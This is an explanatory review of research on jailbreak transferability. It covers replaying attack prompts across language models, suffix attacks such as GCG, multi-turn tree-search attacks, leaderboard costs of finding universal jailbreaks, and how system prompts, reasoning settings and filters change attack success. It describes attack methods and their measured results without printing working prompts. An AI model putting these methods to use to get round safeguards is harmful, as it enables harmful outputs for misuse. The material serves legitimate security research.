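Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 harmful requests to model A. A researcher replays those 60 prompts on model B, and 15 work. Model B would have answered three of the 60 requests without any attack. The researcher then runs the method from scratch on model B, and it succeeds on 50 of the 100 requests.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw replay transfer | 15 / 60 | 25% |
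| Success without an attack | 3 / 60 | 5% |
| Replay transfer above baseline | 25% − 5% | 20 percentage points |
| Success of the method on model B | 50 / 100 | 50% |

An attack method can work nearly as well on model B as on model A even if three-quarters of the jailbreak messages it produced for A fail to transfer to B.

The 25% and 50% also have different denominators. The researcher did not replay the 40 prompts that failed on model A, and some of them might have worked on model B. To measure how much the method adds on model B, the researcher would also need to know how many of all 100 requests model B answers without it.

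The meaning of a low replay rate depends on how the two systems differ. If B is another company's model, the prompts may have failed because of how it was trained. If B is an updated or fine-tuned version of A, the update may have fixed some weaknesses. B could also be the same model deployed with an output filter that blocked 45 of the answers, in which case the model itself would be as vulnerable as it was in A.

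### Replaying only the best attacks

Attacks of the same type can vary a lot in strength. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined over 1,000 suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) on Google's Gemma 2. Each was optimised for a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Replaying only the strongest on another model would show what a selective attacker could achieve, but not how well a typical suffix transfers.

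Selection can also make transfer look worse than it is. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of working on each of two models every time it is tried. With one try per model, about 100 will work on the first model, and only about ten of those will work on the second. The apparent transfer rate is 10%, even though the models are equally vulnerable. Replaying the 100 prompts on the first model would reveal the problem, because only about ten would work again.

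Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) corrected for this kind of luck in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 150 small models with 1 billion parameters each. For each of 25 sets of training data, they took three models from separate pretraining runs (the long initial training on text) and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. They collected 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They used half of each model's replies to find the most effective tenth of the prompts on that model, and the other half to measure how well those prompts worked.

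| Measure of transfer | Same pretraining run | New run on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of the top tenth of prompts, relative to the original model | 99.4% | 93.1% |
| Prompts that worked at least 90% of the time and still did | 75.0% | 60.9% |
| Pairs of models in which the best of 91 templates was still the best | 67% | 27% |

The most effective prompts transferred very well as a group, but the best template on one model was usually not the best on a model from another run. Even when one template led another by more than 20 percentage points, the order reversed 8.9% of the time on a model from a new run, compared with 0.05% on a model from the same run. A ranking of attacks on one model may therefore not hold on others.

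Changing the training data as well made little further difference to which prompts worked. Even repeating a run with the same data and random seed didn't closely reproduce the original model's weaknesses, so a developer who retrains a model from scratch should test it again.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones. All 150 also had the same safety training, so attacks probably transfer between them more easily than between models from different companies. The automated judge counted an attack as successful unless it recognised the reply as a refusal, and it missed many refusals. Correcting for this would cut the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. However, human labels on four of the models also showed closer agreement between models from the same run.

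### The suffix attack that started the debate

Researchers have known for years that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others. For language models, much of the interest in transfer comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG searches for a prompt suffix, usually meaningless to a human reader, that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. It uses the model's weights to suggest changes to the suffix, tests them and keeps the best.

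An attacker can't run this search on a closed model, because the search requires access to the weights. But Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that suffixes optimised on open-weight models also jailbroke closed ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. This suggested that anyone could develop an attack privately and then use it on a commercial product.

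Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how reliably this works on 13 open-weight models. They optimised three suffixes for each combination of source models and measured how much the suffixes raised the success rate compared with using no suffix. Suffixes optimised on the original study's source models transferred to some targets, but produced no average gain on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling 7B, all of which had been trained on comparisons between better and worse replies. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, in either direction.

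The method also did badly on some of these models. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points, so their failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the original transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Some suffixes therefore work on models they were not optimised for, but not reliably. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which tested prompt injection against agents rather than jailbreaks by the user, found much the same with newer models. Suffixes optimised on a small Qwen model kept some of their success on larger Qwen models but mostly failed on other companies' models.

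### Attack strength and similar representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether attacks transfer because they are strong on the source model, because the source and target models represent text in similar ways internally, or both. They applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The StrongREJECT judge scored each reply from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten replies, and its success is its highest score.

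To compare two models' representations, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. A model's hidden states place each prompt at a point in a space with many dimensions, so the researchers could find each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. They then calculated

similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model)

The result is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none.

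They counted a highest score of at least 0.5 as success on the target, and used AUROC to measure how well strength on the source predicted that success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC tended to be higher for more similar models, and no very similar pair had a low value. Some dissimilar pairs also had high values, and in a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs.

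AUROC measures how well one model's results predict which prompts will work on another, so it can be high even when most attacks don't transfer. If only 50 prompts work on the target and they are the 50 strongest on the source, AUROC is 1, even if thousands of other strong prompts fail.

Angell and colleagues then used distillation to try to make models more similar. They trained a "student" model to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, mixed with some of the student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. The training included none of the target's answers to harmful requests. Across three pairs of models from different families, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Prompts that worked well against the student also had a higher average success score on the target than before the training.

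In the tests that used the original 10,329 prompts, the transfer rate rose because the student's responses predicted better which prompts would work on the target. The prompts and the target had not changed, so no prompt could have become more effective against the target. For example, Angell described a well-known persona jailbreak that worked very well on the student, Qwen 2.5 7B, but not on the target, Llama 3.1 8B. After the training, Qwen resisted it much better. Prompts like this would tend to no longer count as strong on the student, which raises the measured transfer rate.

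A second test is better evidence of a causal effect. Angell and colleagues optimised new suffixes on each student before and after the training, and those made afterwards transferred better in all three pairs. Angell reports that transfer improved marginally for the smallest models, by almost 50% in relative terms for larger ones, and by even more for the largest.

Even this experiment does not isolate similarity as the cause. The student may also have learned the target's style of answering or some of its refusal behaviour, and either could have improved the suffixes. Training the student on a third model's answers would show whether transfer depends on imitating the target in particular. The experiment also covered only three pairs of models and one training set-up.

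Similar representations of harmless prompts can't fully explain why jailbreaks transfer between models. Someone at Angell's talk pointed out that a model would represent such prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful requests.

*One Leak Away* (2025) found a related correlation between versions of the same model. It used the internal states of Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned copy, with about 75% accuracy. How useful that is depends on how many jailbreaks transferred, because if 70% did, always predicting success would be 70% accurate.

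### Similar behaviour without similar internals

Similar representations may be a sign that two models respond to text in similar ways, not the reason an attack transfers. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a simple network whose output is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, and w converts that representation into an output. Suppose another network has the same representation rotated in space, with its weights adjusted to cancel the rotation. Both networks give the same output for every input, so any attack on the input works equally well on both.

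An attack that changes the internal representation directly usually won't transfer. Adding δ to the representation changes the original network's output by w · δ and the other's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the original network has, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as large an effect on the other. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%.

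Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in real models. Soft prompts, which are learned lists of numbers fed into a model in place of words, mostly failed to transfer between language models. Text suffixes transferred better, but not reliably. The researchers optimised them on two vision-language models at a time and tested them on 14 others, where the success rate of a single attack could range from 0% to 100%.

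These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues. Rotating a representation doesn't change which prompts are neighbours, so the two networks in the example would score as identical on their measure. The measure may reflect similar behaviour as much as similar internal structure.

### How suffixes weaken the refusal signal

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what makes a GCG suffix transferable. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They mostly analyzed whether a suffix made for one request works on another request to the same model.

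The researchers calculated each model's refusal direction by comparing its average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. They then measured how strongly the model's internal state for a request pointed in that direction without a suffix, how far the suffix pushed it the opposite way, and how far the suffix moved it at right angles to that direction. They used these measures in a statistical model to predict whether the suffix would work.

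| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial refusal signal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Each figure is the change in the log odds of success when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages. A coefficient of β multiplies the odds by e^β, so the 1.34 in the last column multiplies them by about 3.8. The push away from refusal was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna. The sideways shift raised the odds on some models and lowered them on others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on any model.

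The evidence on transfer between models comes from only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2, where there were too few successes to find significant effects. The similarity measure used by Angell and colleagues is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. A simpler explanation is that Llama 3.2 was harder to jailbreak.

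All of these coefficients are correlations, and the large ones for push are partly expected, because a model that is about to comply will usually have a weaker refusal signal, whatever the reason.

Ball and colleagues also ran interventions, which had much smaller effects. When they rephrased requests to change the initial refusal signal, a stronger signal was associated with lower attack success, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which explain less than 1% and about 3% of the variation. They also changed GCG on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. Success rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.38% at the two strongest settings. Favouring a larger sideways shift raised success from 1.45% to 2.65% of 2,000 attempts at the best setting. Picking the best setting after seeing the results probably exaggerates both gains.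 Each test also used a single model, so the results do not show that weakening the refusal signal causes transfer between models.

### From single prompts to conversations

Neither Angell and colleagues nor Ball and colleagues tested conversations or agents. Their findings apply most directly to replaying a fixed prompt. Similarity may matter less for a method such as Crescendo, because the attacker can change the next message if another model refuses one that worked on the original.

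A later version of Angell and colleagues' work, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that single-prompt jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona transfer far more often than those that put the request in code. Multi-turn attacks, like persona prompts, mostly use ordinary language, which suggests that they might also transfer fairly well. But an attack on a coding agent also depends on the project files, the tools and how the software handles refusals, so two models with similar representations could still behave differently if their products differ in these ways.

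## Which jailbreaks carry over from one model to another

Whether a jailbreak carries over depends heavily on the target model. In 2026 tests, fixed attacks that worked for most harmful requests on some companies' models rarely or never worked on other companies' models. Attacks often carry over well between models with weaker safeguards, especially if the attacker can rerun the method on the new target instead of reusing old messages.

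### Replaying prompts built for another model

Xu and colleagues used 13 attacks to build prompts on four source models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then sent the prompts to three open-weight targets: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their main measure is

η = (prompts that worked on the target) / (all prompts built on the source)

The denominator includes prompts that failed on the source model, so the measure is the success rate an attacker would get by sending every prompt to the new target, not the share of jailbreaks that worked on the source model and would still work on the target.

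The table shows eight of the 13 attacks. The first column of results comes from a separate test in which Xu and colleagues ran each attack from scratch on ten models, so differences between the first two columns partly reflect the choice of models.

| Attack | Average success, run afresh on ten models | Average success, replayed on three targets | Average ratio of target to source success |
|---|---|---|---|
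| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | 48.6% | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| DrAttack | 25.6% | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2% | 7.8% | 0.31 |
| CipherChat | 27.4% | 3.7% | 0.14 |

LLM-Adaptive, which uses token probabilities to guide its search for a prompt, had the highest replay rate of the 13 attacks, at about 43%. CipherChat, which encodes the request, had the lowest.

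Rerunning an attack method can work much better than reusing its old prompts. GPTFuzzer, which generates variations on existing templates, succeeded on about half of requests when Xu and colleagues ran it afresh, but its old prompts worked less than 8% of the time on new targets.

The 43% is probably too high for well-protected models. When run afresh on each model, LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests to six of the ten models, but on at most 5% of requests to the other four (Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The replay test included no closed models. The low result for Qwen2.5-Max also depends on which requests were used. The attack never worked on that model with HarmBench requests, but it succeeded on 74% of a second set that Xu and colleagues wrote to have little overlap with HarmBench.

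They also measure how unevenly an attack's success is spread over N models:

concentration = Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²

Here αᵢ is the success rate on model i, and the inner sum covers all N models. With ten models, the result is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. Its inverse can be read as an effective number of vulnerable models. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, or about six models. ActorBreaker, the only multi-turn attack of the 13, scores 0.11, or about nine, and its success rate never fell below 25%. An attacker who doesn't know the target model might do better with ActorBreaker, despite its lower replay rate.

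In the last column of the table, a ratio above 1 means that prompts worked better on the target than on the model they were built for. A high ratio alone is poor evidence of a dangerous attack, because it can result from a low success rate on the original model. DrAttack, for example, succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If prompts built there worked 10% of the time on a weaker model, the ratio would be 4, but the attack would still fail 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for high ratios, suggesting that prompts built against a well-protected model can fail there and still get past weaker safeguards elsewhere.

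Replay also saves the tokens needed to find a new prompt. On Llama 3 8B, LLM-Adaptive used an average of about 444,000 tokens, compared with 82,000 for ActorBreaker and fewer than 1,000 for the most efficient attack.

### Learning which jailbreak to try

An attacker may already have a long list of published jailbreaks and only need to know which ones work on the target. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a bandit problem, in which the best option has to be found by trial and error. For each harmful request, an algorithm picks one of 70 known jailbreaks, sees whether it works, and adjusts the probability of picking it again. The attacker can practise on one model and then use the learned probabilities on another, which transfers a preference for certain jailbreaks rather than a finished prompt.

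The learned probabilities transferred well between open-weight models. Those learned on Gemma 3 12B gave a success rate of 87% on Gemma 3 27B, two percentage points below the rate when the algorithm practised on the larger model itself. Practising on Llama 3.3 70B gave success rates of 83% to 91% on five models from other companies.

A good part of the success behind these rates comes from requests that many models answer without a jailbreak. The 15 open-weight models in the study complied with an average of about 44% of the requests when no jailbreak was used. The gain from learning is still large. In the standard test, where practice and attack used the same model, the algorithm behind these transfer results beat a random choice among the 70 jailbreaks by about 27 percentage points.

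Shukla and colleagues also tested transfer to a closed model, the case that matters most to owners of commercial products. They practised on Llama 3.1 8B and then attacked xAI's Grok, with a success rate of 21%. They call this test preliminary. It covers only one pair of models, and the results varied considerably with Grok's settings and the time of day. They also report no comparison with plain requests or randomly chosen jailbreaks on Grok, so the 21% doesn't show how much the practice on Llama helped. The result suggests that transfer from open-weight to closed models is possible, but it isn't a good estimate of how often it happens.

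### One template on 23 models

An independent researcher provided stronger evidence that one attack can work on many companies' models. The researcher found a template that accepts any harmful request and tested it on 23 models from seven providers. The test used 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and a reply counted as a success only if an automated judge gave it a perfect score.

On the nine most vulnerable models, the template succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests. The researcher had needed a few hours to get it working on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models then available, without adapting it to each one. The researcher has not published the template.

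However, the template got no fully jailbroken reply from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The judge flagged one reply from Muse Spark, but on inspection it looked like a false positive. The template jailbroke the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on every request. It therefore carried over more easily between companies than from an older Anthropic model to a newer one.

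Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests when asked directly, mostly on the grounds that the information was already public, but none when the template contained them. An attack that gets more answers from one model can get fewer from another, perhaps because the attack itself is a warning sign.

The template also worked somewhat differently on different models. When the researcher removed its most important component, success fell by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another component made almost no difference on any model tested. A composite attack may carry over widely partly because a model that resists one of its techniques may still be vulnerable to another. If so, training a model against one technique could do little to protect it from the composite attack.

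Target models usually resisted jailbreaks better when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning cut the attack success rate on Kimi K2.5 from 99% to 24%, but raised it on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 92% to 99%.

### Running TEMPEST again on ten models

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested method transfer with TEMPEST, the attack that explores a tree of possible conversations. Its inventors had reported success rates of 97% to 100% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Young replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek V3.1 as the attacker model and ran the attack on ten newer models, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench for each.

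The last column below, calculated from Young's figures, is the total number of messages sent to the target, including those in abandoned branches, divided by the number of successes.

| Target | Success rate | Messages sent to the target | Messages per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 115 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 306 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 715 | 7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2,409 | 24 |
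| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1,269 | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3,318 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 8,038 | 103 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73% | 7,974 | 109 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 4,260 | 77 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 2,804 | 67 |

TEMPEST succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests against six models, and four others were more resistant. The method works on models from many companies. The success rates don't show how much the effort varied. TEMPEST needed about one message per success on Mistral Large 3 and over 100 on each gpt-oss model.

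The results on the weakest targets provide almost no evidence about multi-turn attacks. Mistral Large 3 almost always complied with the first message, so most of the successes against it were single-turn attacks. The attacker's ability to write a good opening prompt is what carried over to these models. The results for the four resistant models provide better evidence about tree search over conversations.

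Young found no significant relationship between a model's size and its resistance, though with only ten models, the test would have detected only a strong one. Gemma 3 12B and the far larger Mistral Large 3 both failed on every request.

The largest contrast is between Kimi K2, at 97%, and Kimi K2 Thinking, at 42%. Young attributes the difference to reasoning because the two share an architecture, but Moonshot released them as separate models, so their training may also differ. TEMPEST also drops conversations that score badly, and it sent Kimi K2 Thinking an average of only 28 messages per request, compared with 80 for gpt-oss-20b. A more persistent search might have raised the 42%.

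DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main judge and one of the targets, which is a weakness in the study. To check its judgments, Young had Llama Guard 3 judge 500 of the conversations. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of them, and DeepSeek labeled 42 more replies harmful than Llama Guard did, or about 8% of the sample. An error of that size would largely preserve the division between the six weak models and the other four.

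The bigger limitation is that all ten target models have open weights, although Young describes them as frontier models. They include no Claude, Gemini or closed GPT model, so the study can't show whether TEMPEST would work as well against the best-protected commercial systems.

### The same 1,500 attacks on four closed models

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against four companies' flagship models in July 2026. Each attack combined techniques from a set of 67, most of them public. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose the other 500.

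An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The cost column gives the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
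|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Every model faced the same 500 expert-chosen attacks, so the counts also give some evidence of whether an attack can be replayed on another model. Of the 500, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These add up to 116 more than 500, so at least 116 attacks, or 30% of those universal on Grok, were universal on both models, though not necessarily in the same domain. None of the 385 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

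Some techniques raised success rates on both vulnerable models and in every domain, while others helped in some cases and hurt in others. The FAR.AI researchers expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well, because companies patch attacks that circulate widely. They think the underlying technique carries over, so they adapted most of the prompts. This is reasonable, but they did not compare the adapted prompts with the originals.

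A model with a count of zero universal jailbreaks can still give harmful answers. In Franco's tests, an automated prompt search drew harmful answers from Fable 5 on 5% of requests. The 75% threshold is also stricter than it looks, because FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6% of the replies that people labelled as jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. If those error rates applied equally to the strongest attacks, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to score above 75%. The counts may therefore leave out many attacks that work often enough for a criminal to use.

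### What the dollar figure measures

The dollar figure is an estimate of what an attacker would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations from FAR.AI's toolkit. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes it as a cost in API credits, the fees for using a company's model through a programming interface. The figure excludes the labour of building the toolkit. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), points out that it isn't a market price either. Someone who copies an existing jailbreak could pay almost nothing.

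About one in 16 random attacks was universal on Grok 4.5 and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two vulnerable models, so an attacker would have to test more attacks on Gemini to find a universal one. FAR.AI's calculation also corrects for attacks that duplicate one another.

The $14,000 figure is a minimum cost, which FAR.AI estimated from a search that found no working jailbreak. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share that would work is probably below about 0.3%, since a higher share would usually have produced at least one success. An attacker would then expect to test more than 300 combinations, and perhaps far more, before finding one that works. FAR.AI converts a limit of this kind into dollars. Spending $14,000 would not necessarily produce a working jailbreak, and the toolkit may not contain one.

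The technical report gives $58 as the cost of developing an attack that is universal in at least one domain, so it doesn't support the announcement's further claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain tested. Even among the expert-chosen attacks, none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5. For cyberattacks alone, the estimated cost on Grok was $24.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact costs, because FAR.AI reports that other ways of calculating cost change the figures but not the order. The difference between $58 and $278 may matter little to a determined attacker, who could afford either. The gap between a few hundred dollars and over $14,000 matters more, though it applies only to this kind of search.

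FAR.AI deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as TEMPEST, so its results are hard to compare directly with Young's. Young's attacker could try many approaches to each request and needed only one to succeed. FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, apart from the request itself, and had to work on most requests in a domain. An adaptive attacker might still get individual harmful answers from a model with no known universal jailbreak. Running TEMPEST on the four closed models, with the same requests and judges, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the targets and how much from the attack method.

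### What public competitions add

Competitions bring in human attackers who adapt as they go. The security company Gray Swan has run 19 public challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Participants don't know the names of the models they attack. In the challenge from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

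This roughly 38-fold spread fits FAR.AI's finding that protection is very uneven, and it comes from newer models and a much larger group of attackers. But the rates measure how often people broke each model, not whether an attack that broke one model also broke another.

Gray Swan also uses attacks from its competitions to test new releases. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards include both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In November 2026, one attempt had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical requests and a 2.9% chance on biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. Attacks developed against other models can therefore still occasionally succeed against the latest ones, although the published rates don't separate replayed attacks from adapted ones, or single-turn attacks from multi-turn ones.

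### Conversations and coding sessions

Most of these replay results are for single prompts. ActorBreaker, at 31%, is the exception, but its result is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues don't specify how they replayed the conversations. Each new target may have written its own replies to the earlier messages, or it may have been given the source model's replies, which would require unusual access.

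Earlier results suggest that an attacker's messages don't always have to fit the target's replies closely. SEMA's attacker writes all its messages in advance and still did well against GPT-4.1-mini. TROJail's attackers respond to each new target, so their mixed results on other models show how well the method transfers, not whether the same messages would work again. To test replay directly, researchers could send the user's messages from one successful conversation to several models, let each write its own replies, and compare the results with those of a fresh attack.

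The Copilot experiment is good evidence that the jailbreak method transfers between the four models it tested in coding sessions, but all four ran inside the same product.

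## Whether a jailbreak carries over between deployments of a model

Some experiments reverse the Copilot comparison by keeping the model the same and changing its settings, system prompt, filters, tools or permissions, or the date of the test. In these experiments, an attack's success rate has risen from almost zero to more than half, while other attacks have become less successful.

### Grok with and without reasoning

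xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast can answer directly or reason first, depending on a setting. Conley and Chang tested both configurations.

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 34.15% | 23.98% | −10.17 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 88.30% | 43.47% | −44.83 |

The multi-turn gap is too large to be due to chance. If each model had the same number of conversations, the margin of error on the difference would be only about 12 points, even if attacks in the same conversation always succeeded or failed together. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, reasoning was off by default, so many users had the more vulnerable configuration without choosing it.

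The two Grok configurations show that a setting can matter a great deal, but reasoning may not protect other models. With the template tested on 23 models, reasoning greatly reduced the attack's success on Kimi K2.5 but slightly raised it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning may not be what protected Grok either, because outsiders can't see whether xAI changes anything else along with the setting, such as hidden instructions.

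The comparison is only indirect evidence about transfer, because Conley and Chang report a rate for each configuration but not which attacks worked on both. If both faced the same list of attacks, at least 31.77% of the list must have worked on both (88.30 + 43.47 − 100). At least 73% of the attacks that worked with reasoning on would then also have worked with it off, but only 36% to 49% of those that worked with reasoning off would have worked with it on. This would still be method transfer, because the attacker adapted its messages to the replies.

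Both rates describe a bare model reached through an API, and nobody can convert them into rates for a filtered product. If a company added a filter that stopped 95% of the attacks that succeed with reasoning off, about 4% of all attacks would get through, far fewer than the 43% that succeed with reasoning on and no filter. Cisco's Amy Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it, and that the base model sets the floor for any product. Her advice about filters is reasonable, but attacks on a product can succeed less or more often than attacks on the bare model. The wrong system prompt or set of tools can make a model easier to jailbreak than it was alone.

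### System prompts unrelated to safety

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether jailbreak prompts built for one deployment work in another. They built attack prompts against seven small open-weight models in their default state, then sent the same prompts to the same models under five system prompts, each describing a personality trait such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. The system prompts weren't meant to affect safety, and no harmful request succeeded under any of them without an attack.

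The table shows results for LAA, an attack that uses token probabilities to search for a prompt, on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Default state | Lowest of five personalities | Highest of five personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 92% | 100% |
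| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |

In a test in the default state, Llama 2 7B would have seemed almost immune to this attack, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B would have seemed about equally vulnerable. System prompts can also make an attack fail. They cut the success rate of AutoDAN, another automated attack, on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to as little as 2%.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. That count overstates how consistent the effect is, because the best of five results will often beat a single one, and some of the gains amount to one or two requests.

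No personality was reliably safe or unsafe. The conscientious personality raised LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B by 56 percentage points, but raised PAIR's by only 4. Rewording a personality prompt also changed the success rate. On Llama 2 13B, LAA succeeded on 6% of requests under the original agreeable prompt and on an average of 18.4% under ten paraphrases of it.

Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that people had shared online. On Llama 2 13B, a philosophy tutor role raised jailbreak success by 50 points compared with the model's default state, while a performance engineer role lowered it by 10. So a company that gives a model a harmless-sounding role can't assume that the developer's safety results still apply. But these models are old and small, and the effect may be weaker in current commercial ones.

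### An attack developed on a stand-in

If a model has a filter, an attack has to get past both. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a defended system from the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, an input classifier and an output classifier, with both classifiers using Google's Gemma 2 9B. They then compared PAP, an ordinary persuasion attack, with attacks designed for layered safeguards.

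| Attack | Success on the defended system |
|---|---|
| PAP | 0% |
| STACK, developed with feedback from the defended system | 71% |
| STACK, developed on a stand-in | 33% |

The test used ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously dangerous requests. A request counted as a success if any of up to 40 attempts got the maximum harmfulness score.

PAP worked on more than 71% of these requests when the model had no filters, and on none when it had them. But that 0% understates what a more determined attacker could do. The attack developed on the stand-in worked on a third of requests, compared with 71% for the attack developed on the real system. Not all of the gap is a loss from transfer, because the researchers developed the two attacks in different ways and the 71% comes from the best of four versions.

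The test that produced the 33% favoured the attacker in several ways. The stand-in contained the same Qwen3-14B model as the real system, and only its classifiers differed. Someone attacking a closed commercial model wouldn't have a copy of it. McKenzie and colleagues also chose the most promising attacks by testing them on the real system's separate classifiers, so they had used the target's safeguards before the final test. They argue that an attacker could choose attacks by testing the whole system instead, but they didn't try it.

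The output classifier also ran only after the reply was complete. Many products display a reply as the model writes it and filter it along the way. McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred attack to fail against such a filter, though a user might see the start of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

The researchers set the filters to reject 15% of harmless requests, a rate they consider too high for most products. A more permissive filter would probably have let more attacks through.

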